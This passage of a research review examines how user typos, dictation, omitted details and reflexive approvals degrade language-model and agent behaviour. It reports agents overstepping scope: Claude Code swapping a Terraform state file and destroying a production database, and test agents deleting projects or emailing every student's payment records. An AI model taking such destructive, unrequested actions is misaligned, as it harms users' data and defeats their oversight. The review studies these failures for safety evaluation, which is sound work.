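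Models cope better with lifelike errors than with artificial ones. Zhao and colleagues found this when they compared their two sets, and Hu and colleagues found that models did slightly better with neighbouring-key errors than with random letters. Estimates from harsher tests can therefore mislead. For instance, *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, a 2026 paper on legal benchmarks, cites losses of roughly 20% to 33% from typing and grammar errors as a reason to expect worse legal help for people without a lawyer. That figure comes from PromptRobust, a 2023 test that used deliberately damaging changes, so it is a better guide to the effect of an attacker's typing errors than of a litigant's.

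Zhao and colleagues tested 18 open models in up to 12 languages. On Belebele, a multiple-choice test, the Qwen models' score fell from just over 50 to about 45 at a typing-error rate of 10%. This fits poorly with HIVE's finding that accuracy holds until about 12% of words are wrong. One possible reason is that HIVE uses only English, and Zhao and colleagues found that models were generally less robust in languages with less training text.

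Larger models handle typing errors better than smaller ones. In the Gemma family, the smallest models lost 9.9% and the largest 3.7%. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) also reports that larger models are less affected but still lose some accuracy.

Which word contains the error also matters. Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues (2020) found in *Adv-BERT* that errors in informative words reduced the performance of BERT, an early language model, the most. If this holds for newer models, misspelling a drug's name will matter more than misspelling "please".

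### Dictation

When people dictate a message, the model receives a transcript, which some dictation tools first tidy with a second language model. Users who say exactly what they mean may still send something different if they don't reread the result.

Hu and colleagues imitated dictation by having a language model rewrite written questions as speech. They used no recordings, so the experiment leaves out most of the mishearings that real speech recognition produces. Even so, the dictated versions lowered accuracy more than typing errors did. Conversational speech lowered it by 7.4% and a more careful, lecture-like style by 4.1%. Filler words such as "um" were only part of the problem. Adding them to a clean question lowered accuracy by 4.4%, but deleting them from the conversational version did not improve it.

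The team looked for the cause of the errors in 20 arithmetic questions that one model had answered correctly in written form but not in conversational form. None of the failures was a calculation error. In 11 cases the model had misread how the facts fitted together. One question involved two DVDs, played 356 and 135 times, and stated that a DVD breaks after 1,000 plays. The model correctly applied the limit to each disc in the written version and found 1,509 plays left, but in the rambling spoken version it applied a single limit to the pair and found 509.

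The worst results came when a language model compressed the spoken question into a concise, textbook-like one, which lowered accuracy by 24.1%. The same model judged that only 73% of the compressed questions kept the original meaning, and accuracy on those fell by 14.9%.

Thinking repaired most of the damage from typing errors, but it didn't help with compression, which lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 27.0 percentage points without thinking and 33.5 with it. This fits the distinction between visible errors and plausible wrong inputs. A model can often work out a misspelt word by thinking, but if compression has removed a condition and the question still reads smoothly, more thinking may only produce a better-reasoned answer to the wrong question.

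### Patient messages

Medical advice is harder to score than arithmetic because a typing error may change the answer without making it worse. A study therefore has to measure both whether the answer changed and whether it got worse. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues measured both in *The Medium is the Message*, a 2025 paper from MIT, using 225 descriptions of patients and their questions. Some were artificial cancer cases and others were posts from a Reddit forum.

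The team made nine changes that did not alter the medical facts. They swapped or removed the patient's gender, made the language uncertain or colourful, added exclamation marks, typing errors or extra spaces, and put all the text in lower case or capitals. Four models answered each version, and one of them also extracted three recommendations from every reply: whether the patient should manage the problem at home, whether to visit a clinician, and whether to get a clinical resource such as a test.

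Models' answers vary even when the message is identical, so the team asked the unaltered question again and subtracted the variation it found. The table gives the remaining effect of typing errors in percentage points, and an asterisk marks statistically significant effects.

| Effect of typing errors | Managing at home | Visiting a clinician | Getting a resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice changed | 7.01* | 3.14* | 0.88* |
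| Advice changed to less care | 0.96 | 1.90* | −0.60 |
| Advice wrongly changed to less care | 1.79* | 1.08 | −0.07 |

Typing errors made all three recommendations less stable, but the rise in wrongly reduced care was significant only for managing at home. The 1.79 in the bottom row can exceed the 0.96 above it because the bottom row covers only the cases for which clinicians had supplied a reference answer. If the estimate is right, typing errors would lead these models to send about 18 more patients in every thousand home without the care they needed. Colourful language had a larger effect, changing the advice on managing at home by 12.93 points and increasing wrongly reduced care by 5.90 points.

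In a second experiment, the models diagnosed patients in about 1,300 cases, some of them presented as conversations. Typing errors lowered accuracy by about 7%, but each of the seven changes tested, including putting the text in lower case, lowered it by roughly 5% to 9%. These similar losses suggest that the models were fragile in general rather than that misspellings are especially dangerous. Gourabathina and colleagues also interpret their results as a sign of general fragility, not of a predictable effect of any one change.

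The typing-error test was run on GPT-4, two versions of Llama 3 and a medical model called Palmyra-Med, all of which are now old. Nobody seems to have repeated it on the leading models of 2026. The results on model size and thinking suggest that the effect would be smaller today, but they don't show how much smaller.

It would also help to know how much doctors' advice changes when a patient's message is badly typed. For *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), clinicians answered the same triage questions as the models, without seeing the models' answers. The versions they read differed in gender, style and format but not in spelling, so we still lack a comparison of doctors and models on typing errors.

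Joshi and colleagues' results are more reassuring. They tested three models, none of them a current frontier system, on three health-related tasks with typing errors, words replaced by similar-sounding ones, and words removed. In 151 of 270 conditions, performance fell by less than 5% or improved. Removing words did the most damage, and typing errors did comparatively little.

### Numbers, names and a missing "not"

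Most of this evidence concerns visible errors, largely because of how researchers score the tests. One of HIVE's example questions begins "Miguel uses 2 pads of paper a week" and asks how many sheets Miguel uses every month. If the program changed the 2 to a 3, the correct answer to the new question would no longer match the stored answer, and the benchmark would mark it wrong. HIVE therefore never puts typing errors into numbers. MulTypo leaves both digits and number words unchanged, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this makes its errors slightly less realistic.

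This approach is sensible for measuring whether a model can understand noisy text, but it excludes wrong doses, dates and amounts of money, which are some of the most harmful slips a user can make. HIVE's wrong-letter errors also produce non-words. HIVE does replace some words with homophones, such as "weak" for "week", which lowers performance by only 0.4%, but a reader can still tell what the user meant by "2 pads of paper a weak".

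*Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors* (2024) leaves numbers out of one kind of typing error for a different reason, which is that users typically notice and correct errors in numbers. This is an assumption, and it is just as plausible that users typically miss them. Spelling checkers underline "paoer" but not a 5 that should have been 50, and a wrong number looks normal when the user rereads it. The two large typing studies don't settle this, because their overall error rates combine digits with letters.

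Short words can matter as much as numbers. HIVE deleted articles and prepositions and found a loss of only 0.2%, but deleting "not" turns "do not send the draft to Anna" into an instruction to send it. A model could then read every word correctly and still do the opposite of what the user meant.

Some medical studies come closer to testing wrong values. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, built an automated attacker that alters medical questions in six ways, one of which is to introduce a physiological impossibility. Under the full set of attacks, the median model changed 94% of its correct answers to wrong ones. This is weak evidence about honest users, because the attacker had up to five rounds to find and combine the methods that worked. An impossible value is also easy to see as an error, unlike a wrong dose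 that looks plausible.

Researchers have also tested whether models find errors when asked to. *Performance of large language models in prescription review* tested five models on prescriptions from a Chinese pharmacists' competition. The models did well on unsuitable dosage forms and routes of administration but missed many errors in complex prescriptions, such as those for children and cancer patients. A model that misses an error while searching for one will probably do no better when a user asks about something else and mentions a wrong dose in passing.

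Most of the tools for a direct test already exist. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) includes a prompt that tells a language model to insert one potentially harmful error, such as a wrong dose, into a medical answer, to test whether automatic graders detect it. A tester could adapt the prompt to change a dose in the user's question instead, keep the original question as a record of what the user meant, and check whether the model's answer flags the new dose or just uses it.

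### Whether typing errors change refusals

Typing errors could also affect whether a model refuses a request. A misspelling might make a harmless question look suspicious, so an honest user gets no help. It might also hide a word that a safeguard relies on. For example, a filter that looks for signs of suicidal thoughts could miss a message from someone too distressed to type accurately.

*Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), a survey, distinguishes accidental misspellings from intentional ones. Failure rates for intentional misspellings don't carry over to accidental ones, and the 2024 study that left out numbers has the same limitation. Its method tries to disrupt a model's reasoning by searching for natural-looking errors that push the model towards the reply "Sorry, I'm unable to answer the question", and it selects the errors that succeed.

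A direct test would take little extra work, because developers already keep sets of harmless requests to check for over-refusal and sets of harmful ones to check their safeguards. They could add realistic typing errors to both sets and compare the refusal rates with those from repeated runs of the unaltered requests.

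## Missing information and unclear requests

A request with no spelling errors can still leave out information the system needs. As in the earlier example of the person with kidney disease who asks about painkillers, the user may have forgotten the information, which is a slip, or may not know that it matters, which is a mistake. The user may also wrongly assume that the system already has it, which is another kind of mistake. For example, someone who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, may ask an assistant to "plan five healthy dinners" without mentioning the drug, because they mentioned it a month ago and think the assistant kept a note. The omission matters because a sudden increase in leafy vegetables can make warfarin less effective.

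If a user doesn't mention their medicines because they assume the assistant remembers them, a page listing what it remembers may help. Asking "Do you take any medicines?" helps whatever the reason for the omission.

In most of the experiments below, researchers remove information from a complete request and record what the system does. The results show how well systems handle missing information, but not how often people leave it out or why.

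### What people leave out when they describe symptoms

A medical trial at the University of Oxford recorded what information real people left out. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in the UK written scenarios, from a set of ten, in which they had fallen ill at home. Participants had to name the medical conditions they thought were relevant and choose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

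Given the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people using the models, and was no worse at choosing the right action.

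Incomplete messages explain only part of this drop. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model. So about 26 points of the 60-point drop arose before users received a relevant suggestion, and the other 34 arose after, when users left the suggestion out of their answer. Missing information can explain at most the first 26 points, because the models also misread some messages that contained enough information.

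The researchers read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and 7 of those 16 users added symptoms later, either on their own or because the model asked. With so few transcripts, the true share of incomplete first messages could be anywhere from about 36% to 70%. In one conversation about gallstones, the user did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

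Two other users described symptoms of a bleed around the brain to GPT-4o in very similar words. Both reported a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one wrote that the headache had come on suddenly, which is the classic warning sign. The model told that user to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues cite this as an example of inconsistent answers, though the missing detail may explain some of the difference. Even without that detail, the symptoms both users gave could mean meningitis, so a good assistant would have treated them as urgent.

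It is hard to say how many of the omissions were slips. Participants were describing a written case, not their own pain, and the researchers had added irrelevant details so that people had to pick out what mattered, so many omissions were probably judgements about relevance. One participant seems to have withheld information on purpose, to check the model's suggestions against it. Bean and colleagues point out that doctors interview patients because patients may not know which symptoms are important, and this ignorance is the second of the three causes. A sick person at home might forget more than a participant with a written scenario.

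The trial also tested a cheaper method that many researchers now use, in which a language model, called a simulated user, plays the human side of a conversation. Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations with the same three models. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real participants. Their scores had no relationship to the human scores for naming conditions and only a weak one for choosing an action, so they did not show which scenarios people would find difficult. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients chose the right action either every time or never, whereas real people varied.

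The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now old. Newer models have more medical knowledge and may interview patients better. But the models in the trial could already name a relevant condition nearly every time, so more medical knowledge alone would not have closed the gap.

### The DataTalks.Club deletion

An agent that lacks an input can take a wrong action before anyone notices the input is missing. In February 2026, Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course platform DataTalks.Club, lost the platform's entire database this way. The only detailed account is Grigorev's own, *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026).

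Grigorev was moving a different website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS, with the help of Claude Code. Both projects used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes servers, databases and networks according to a written description. Terraform keeps a "state file" that lists everything it has created. Without that file, Terraform has no record of what exists and will try to create it all again.

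| Step | What happened | Whose step it was |
|---|---|---|
| Shared setup | Grigorev added the new website to the setup that ran the course platform, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Claude had advised keeping them separate. | User's judgement |
| Missing state file | Grigorev started work on a new computer. The state file was still on the old one. | User's slip, or possibly a mistake |
| Duplicate resources | Claude ran Terraform, which began to build everything again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and cancelled the command, but Terraform had already created some of them. | User's judgement to delegate; agent's action |
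| Clean-up | Grigorev told Claude to find the duplicates and delete only those. | User's judgement |
| Swapped file | Grigorev fetched the old Terraform folder so that Claude could compare the two sets of resources. Claude unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the real course platform. | Agent's action, which the user didn't notice |
| Destroy command | Claude announced that it would use Terraform's "destroy" command because this would be cleaner and simpler. Grigorev thought this logical and let it run. | Agent's action; user's judgement |

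The command deleted the servers, the network, the database and its automatic backups. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries, including one table with 1,943,200 rows. Around midnight, Grigorev paid for a faster support plan, which added about 10% to the monthly bill. AWS staff found a backup copy that Grigorev could not see and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion.

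Grigorev's account leaves it unclear whether the case began with a slip. In the timeline, Grigorev writes of having "forgot to use the state file", which would be a lapse, but later writes of having assumed that the file was already stored online, which would be a mistake. People may not be able to say afterwards which kind of error they made, and this will be a problem for anyone who tries to count slips by interviewing users.

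The missing file did little damage by itself. It led to some duplicate resources, which Grigorev noticed because the list was much too long. The serious harm came during the repair. With the current state file in place, the destroy command should have removed only what Terraform had just created, but Claude had swapped in the old file, so the command applied to the real platform. The deletion happened because the missing information arrived late and in a form that the agent misused. To find this failure, a test would have to continue past the agent's response to the incomplete request, until the simulated user notices the gap and fills it.

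Grigorev accepts the blame for relying too much on the agent and on backups that nobody had fully tested. Grigorev now runs every Terraform command by hand, stores the state file online, keeps backups that Terraform doesn't control, and has switched on deletion protection.

### Harmless instructions that lead agents to do harm

A single accident can't show how often agents behave like this, and waiting for more is slow, so researchers have tried to produce such failures on purpose. An early attempt, ToolEmu (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2024), studied the risks of underspecified instructions in a sandbox emulated by a language model, according to *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026). The model only imitates the results of each action, so an agent can delete a pretend database without consequences, but the test is only as realistic as the imitation. ToolEmu also relied on scenarios that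 the researchers constructed by hand.

*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AutoElicit, which automates the search for "unintended behaviour" in agents running on a working Ubuntu desktop. Behaviour counts as unintended if it meets four conditions: the agent departs from what the user wanted; the instruction and surroundings are harmless, with no attacker involved; the action is unsafe, for example because it leaks private data or destroys files; and the agent works towards the harmful result on purpose, usually because it has misread the request.

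The last condition excludes ordinary execution errors. If an agent means to save a file but accidentally clicks "Delete", AutoElicit doesn't count the error, because Jones and colleagues expect more capable agents to stop making such errors. The user still loses the file, so AutoElicit covers only part of the harm that agents do in response to harmless requests.

The search has two stages. In the first, a language model reads a task from OSWorld, an existing set of computer tasks, and a description of the screen, then proposes a plausible harm and a small change to the instruction that would make it more likely. Three other models score each proposal for realism, harmlessness of wording and severity of the potential harm. This stage produced 361 altered instructions, called "seeds", from 66 tasks. In the second stage, an agent carries out the altered instruction and another model checks whether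 it did harm. If not, a model rewrites the instruction and the agent tries again, up to ten times. Each rewrite must pass a check that it still looks like an innocent request.

One successful instruction asked the agent to clean up "untracked files" in a software project before publishing the latest changes. Untracked files are those the version-control system has not yet recorded. It had recorded no files in this project, so the agent deleted the whole project. In another instruction, the user wanted to email students who hadn't paid their tuition and asked the agent to include supporting finance documents. The agent attached a record of every student's payments.

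With Claude 4.5 Haiku as the agent, the search found harm for up to 72.5% of the seeds based on operating-system tasks and up to 60.8% of those based on tasks involving several applications. Haiku had done no harm on any of these tasks in five attempts at the original instruction, so the changed wording did matter. The larger Claude 4.5 Opus was no safer, as the search found harm for 85.0% of a sample of 60 operating-system seeds and 86.7% of a sample of 60 multi-application seeds.

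Human reviewers confirmed 79.5% of a sample of harms that the automatic judge had flagged. If the same proportion held for Haiku's operating-system seeds, the 72.5% would fall to about 58%. For Haiku, about one seed in ten led to harm that the judge rated high or critical.

These percentages don't measure how often real users' requests go wrong, because the search keeps rewriting a request until something goes wrong. Between 69% and 86% of its successes needed at least one rewrite, and a sample of ordinary requests would contain few of these phrases. Most of the altered instructions are also underspecified requests rather than slips. In one, the imagined user meant to type "clean up the untracked files" but didn't foresee how the agent would interpret it.

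The transfer results are a little closer to ordinary use because they involve no further search. The researchers took 117 instructions that human reviewers had confirmed as harmful with Haiku or Opus and gave each one three times to seven other agents. Depending on the agent, between 35.0% and 53.8% of the instructions caused harm at least once. Since one harmful run in three was enough to count, the share of individual runs that caused harm could be as low as a third of each figure, which puts it between 12% and 35% for the most robust agent. Many agents evidently share a weakness to these phrases. The researchers' analysis found that agents don't reliably fall back on cautious defaults, such as keeping data or limiting a change to what the user named, when the instruction doesn't state them.

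### Whether agents notice the gap

An agent that receives an incomplete request can guess, look for the answer, stop or ask. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested which of these options coding agents choose when they maintain software systems. The researchers wrote 69 tasks, such as deleting an old branch of a project, and varied the wording of each to produce 2,208 prompts. The prompts differed in how clearly the user stated the action, how precisely the user named the target, and how much damage an error could do. The agents could run commands without approval, and a program checked exactly what they had changed.

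Vague targets caused the most problems. When the instruction named the target exactly, 67.9% of the runs in which an agent acted were fully correct and 9.6% affected a wrong object. With the vaguest wording, such as "the old one", 8.6% were correct and 75.1% affected a wrong object. Agents were almost as likely to act when an error would spread to a shared or live system (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%).

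The next table gives results for every run, including those where the agent did nothing. A harness is the program that connects a model to its tools and manages its instructions.

| Harness and model | Asked a question | Went beyond the intended target or scope | Did exactly what the user intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.5% | 27.0% | 21.4% |
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.3% | 27.9% | 19.8% |
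| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 31.8% | 32.6% | 15.5% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 10.5% | 32.2% | 25.3% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 1.7% | 46.3% | 36.8% |

The same Codex model asked the user questions three times as often in one harness as in the other, so how often an agent asks depends on the harness as well as the model. Ji and colleagues recommend choosing a harness with a built-in way of asking the user. But in this comparison the extra questions didn't reduce harm. The share of runs that went too far stayed at about 32%, while the share of correct runs fell by ten points. The extra questions seem to have come mostly in runs where the agent would otherwise have acted correctly or stopped quietly.

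The kind of information that is missing also matters. Huang and colleagues rewrote 48 tasks so that the goal, the context or the rules were ambiguous or absent, and ran each version with five models in four harnesses. With complete instructions, the agents finished the task and obeyed the rules in 76.5% of runs. This fell to 12.5% when the goal was missing and to 19.4% when the context was missing. When the rules were missing, the agents still finished 77.5% of the tasks, but they never both finished a task and obeyed the rules.

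That zero partly reflects the scoring, which required agents to obey rules that nobody had told them. Few people would blame an assistant for breaking such a rule, but some of the rules forbade opening files with passwords or other protected material, and an agent could reasonably have asked before doing so. Agents seldom asked when the rules were unclear. Huang and colleagues estimate that if users had fully answered the questions the agents did ask, success would have risen by 24 points on requests with a missing goal but by only 3 on requests with missing rules. A missing rule is harder to notice than a missing goal because the request still looks normal, just as a plausible wrong input is harder to notice than a visible error.

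Vague wording can also hide missing information. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed details from long office and programming tasks, either by deleting them or by replacing them with a vague phrase such as "the file". They found that vague phrases could be especially troublesome because agents often made a confident wrong assumption, whereas deleting the detail sometimes led them to notice the gap. If this holds generally, a user who leaves out a file name may be safer than one who refers to the file vaguely.

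### Whether agents ask the right questions

Earlier tests of this ability were simpler. Pu and colleagues describe two from 2025. QuestBench is a set of reasoning problems that each lack exactly one fact. In UserBench, simulated users start with a vague goal and reveal their preferences gradually. In real work, many facts are missing and most of them don't matter, so an agent also has to choose what to ask about.

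Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, found a way to measure this choice. In their 43 planning tasks, an agent might have to schedule drivers while the user holds several facts that are missing from the records, such as that one van must be back by 10:00. A solver, which is a program that finds the best plan exactly, calculates how much each fact matters. A plan's loss is 0 if it is the best possible, 1 if nobody could carry it out, and otherwise the fraction by which it falls short. The value of asking about a fact is then:

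the minimum, over all plans, of max(loss if the fact is true, loss if it is false)

If the same plan is best either way, asking has a value of 0. In a task about blending sweets, for example, a new price for glucose syrup lowered the profit but didn't change the best recipe, so asking about it had no value. A new price for maltose did change the recipe, and asking about it was worth 0.093. The formula uses only the worse of the two outcomes and leaves out how likely each is. To study slips with it, researchers would need to add the probability that a user leaves the fact out.

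The researchers paired many of the important facts with similar ones that made no difference, such as the return time of a van that would be back early anyway. Of the four recent models they tested, the three that regularly asked questions learned the important facts only 5 to 12 percentage points more often than the unimportant ones. Without the missing facts, the share of first plans that were impossible to carry out ranged from 58% for the best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, to 98%. When the models had all the facts from the start, the range was 5% to 28%. On one group of large tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked roughly 11 questions per task and still learned only 37% of the important facts.

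The test is harsher than real life because the user answers only questions about a specific object. "Any other constraints?" gets no useful reply, though a helpful colleague would answer it. The usual tests, however, are too gentle because simulated users pass on more than people do, as they did in the Oxford trial. When 19 people played the user, in 43% of their replies to a wrong plan they said or hinted that it was wrong without stating the fact that would correct it. An ordinary simulated user did this in only 7% of replies. Tang and colleagues used the human replies to build a more realistic simulated user, which withheld the fact in 48% of cases.

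### What needless questions cost

If there is no penalty for asking questions, an agent could ask about everything. Pu and colleagues measured how much agents gain from being able to ask. In one group of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved every complete task at least once in three attempts. After the researchers removed information, it solved 47% of the tasks without asking questions and 78% when it could question a simulated user. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 97% of its attempts in this group and gained about as much as Opus, which asked in 73%. Gemini 3 Flash never asked in the programming tasks.

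The same researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was sitting beside it and happy to answer, or that the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. The model asked 266 questions in 300 attempts with the attentive user and 124 with the busy one, and its average gain from asking fell from 25.6 points to 16.7. It kept about two-thirds of the benefit while asking less than half as many questions, which suggests that it can to some extent tell which questions are worth asking.

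*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025), which compares people with language models, reports that people seldom ask for clarification when wording is ambiguous, and that speakers often seem to leave it ambiguous on purpose to save effort. The people who did ask tended to act first and then check that they had done the right thing. Checking afterwards is sensible when an action is easy to undo, but it doesn't help much if an agent has already deleted the wrong database.

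Telling a model to be more careful works poorly. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models given this instruction either asked about every query or asked vague questions that didn't address the missing information. They propose training models to ask, rather than just telling them to be careful.

Telling a model to check for missing evidence can make it worse at medical cases it could have solved. Afrasyab (2026), in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, had four models list the evidence they had and the evidence they lacked before answering clinical questions. The models asked for missing information in 63.8% of answers, up from 10.6%, and the share of answers that an automatic judge rated unsafely overconfident fell from 49.3% to 24.7%. A second judge's ratings showed about half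 that improvement. But on cases that already contained all the necessary information, correct diagnoses fell from 80.3% to 50.3%. The drop was close to zero for GPT-5.5 and 58 percentage points for Gemini 3.5 Flash, so a developer would have to measure it for each model.

A question from the assistant can also change how the user treats the answer. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as renting a flat. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Each person saw three answers, which the researchers had prepared in advance. Two of the three broke a stated requirement, for example by proposing a two-week delivery when the limit was one week.

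People who had answered questions were more satisfied and spent less time reading the result, an average of 55 seconds compared with 81 in the other group. They accepted more of the faulty answers unchanged (52% compared with 39%), but also more of the correct ones (76% compared with 61%). So they were no worse at telling good answers from bad, but were more willing to accept both kinds. They were most likely to miss a fault in the part of the plan that a question had covered, even though the question was about a different detail.

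If users accept 52% of faulty answers after a clarifying question and 39% without one, questions reduce the number of faulty answers users accept only if they cut the total number of faulty answers by more than about a quarter, since 39 ÷ 52 = 0.75. Asking for a missing dose or folder name could easily achieve this. Asking about the tone of an email probably couldn't, and it might also make the user less likely to notice that the email is going to the wrong person.

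## Misclicks and approvals given without reading

A user who words a request perfectly can still click the wrong thing. Slips at the interface often don't appear in the text a model receives, so testers who work only from prompts will miss them.

### Slips at the interface

The most familiar slip is picking the wrong item from a list, such as the wrong file, account or recipient. Hospitals have studied this closely because clinicians sometimes order drugs and tests on screen with the wrong patient's record open. According to *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, clinicians place more than 99.9% of orders for the right patient, but the rest could still amount to about 600,000 wrong-patient orders a year in the United States. In emergency departments, where staff often care for several patients at once, the error rate may reach 2 per 1,000 orders.

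Researchers often count these slips by searching for orders that a clinician cancels and soon re-enters for a different patient. *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry* (Garrod, Fox and Rutter, 2023) reviews 15 papers on such searches. *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to order errors in general. The method misses any wrong order that nobody corrected. Developers could look for a similar pattern in agents' logs, such as a user restoring one folder and then having the agent delete the one next to it.

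Users also send messages too early. In many chat windows the Enter key sends the message, so someone who wants a new line may send half a request. If that half is "Delete everything in the backup folder" and the user was about to add "from before 2020", the agent receives a clear instruction to delete too much. A programmer with one terminal connected to a test server and another to the live server can type a command into the wrong one.

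In a mode error, the user forgets which setting is active, as Norman's writer did when typing text into an editor that was waiting for commands. Agents have modes too. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, has a setting that makes the agent ask before it runs any command outside an approved list. In *Run mode not respected* (2026), the user Paul_Boudreaux complained that approving a single command had changed this setting for all later work, because the prompt included a ticked box labelled "Enable Auto-review". Cursor replied that the box was an intentional nudge and that the new mode still checks risky commands. But a user who approves a command without noticing the box may still expect the agent to ask.

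### From the prompt to the click

When an agent proposes an action, such as a command, the program that runs the agent checks the action against its rules. It lets some actions through, typically reading files or working inside a sandbox. For others, it pauses the agent and shows the user a permission prompt. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI, of which 720 would have interrupted the user with a prompt.

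*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line, and that some ask only "Allow this action?" The effect of even a short command can be unclear. As *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out, a user who approves "python3 setup.py" approves whatever code is in that script.

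OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a choice between approving an action once and approving that type of action for the whole session. Accidentally choosing the second is a small slip with large consequences, because it also removes later prompts where the user might have noticed a problem.

An approval given without reading can be a choice or a slip. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of AI about times when they had accepted its work without checking it. One knew it was happening and called it a problem of discipline. Another said that when busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly." A log would record the same click for both, even though the first person is making a choice and the second is closer to Norman's capture error, in which a practised action takes over.

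### How approving becomes a habit

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many users click by reflex. The rate alone is weak evidence for this, because most commands are harmless and an attentive user would approve nearly all of them. OpenAI's automated reviewer, which can't get bored, approves 99.1% of the requests it receives. Anthropic adds that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, but they may do so simply because they want something slightly different.

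An Anthropic experiment is more informative because the company knew the right answer. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

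If harmless prompts train people to approve, that would explain the decline. However, about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early in the session, before they had much time to form a habit. They may have brought the habit from earlier work, or never have meant to read the prompts. They were also in a test environment, so they had less to lose than developers working on their own code. Anthropic has an interest in the outcome, because it used the result to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check.

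Older research on security warnings supports this. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) describes a study in which 53% of participants clicked through a warning on a banking site and entered their passwords. In another, researchers scanned people's brains and found that activity in visual processing areas fell as security warnings were repeated. This suggests that people partly stop seeing a warning before they decide whether to obey it. Attention recovers after a period without warnings, and changing a warning's appearance can counter the decline. People also apply what they remember of one site's warnings to other sites, so users may bring habits formed elsewhere even to an agent that seldom asks for approval.

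Users also turn prompts off. In June 2026, by Anthropic's count, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without a prompt, and nearly all of them had a rule broad enough to let almost anything run. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users allowed every command beginning with "python". Of the 16 people surveyed for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only 3 read prompts carefully.

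These habits contribute to real losses. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 reports of agents harming users' files. In 80, the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31, the user had approved a prompt that did not make the effect clear.

### Citibank's mistaken payment

Approval can fail even when the action is rare and several people check it. In August 2020, Citibank meant to send $7.8 million in interest to the lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. As Dickinson Law's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022) explains, the bank's software, Flexcube, could handle the transaction only as if Revlon were repaying its loans in full, so staff had to redirect the principal to an internal account. They filled in the form wrongly, and Citibank sent the lenders about $894 million of its own money.

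Three people had approved the payment: one who entered it, one who checked it and a senior manager. The trial court found in 2021 that staff needed to fill in three fields to keep the principal inside the bank, but had filled in only one, and that all three people believed one was enough. The error was a mistake about how the software worked, not a slip, although Dickinson Law calls it a "fat finger" mistake. A second person can often spot a wrong entry, but these checkers shared the first person's false belief, so the form looked right to them. Flexcube did warn that funds would leave the bank, but that was also true of the intended interest payment, and the warning didn't state the amount.

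Citibank discovered the error the next day. It recovered about $385 million, according to Midpage's *In re Citibank* (2022), a summary of the appeal. The trial court let the remaining lenders keep roughly $500 million, but the appeals court overturned that ruling in 2022.

A London trader at another Citigroup company made a true slip on 2 May 2022. The trader meant to sell $58 million of shares but typed the value in the field for the number of units. This created an order worth $444 billion, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the FCA, Britain's financial regulator. A pop-up listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 lines visible without scrolling, and the trader overrode every one the system allowed traders to override. Another pop-up showed the total value of what remained of the order, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

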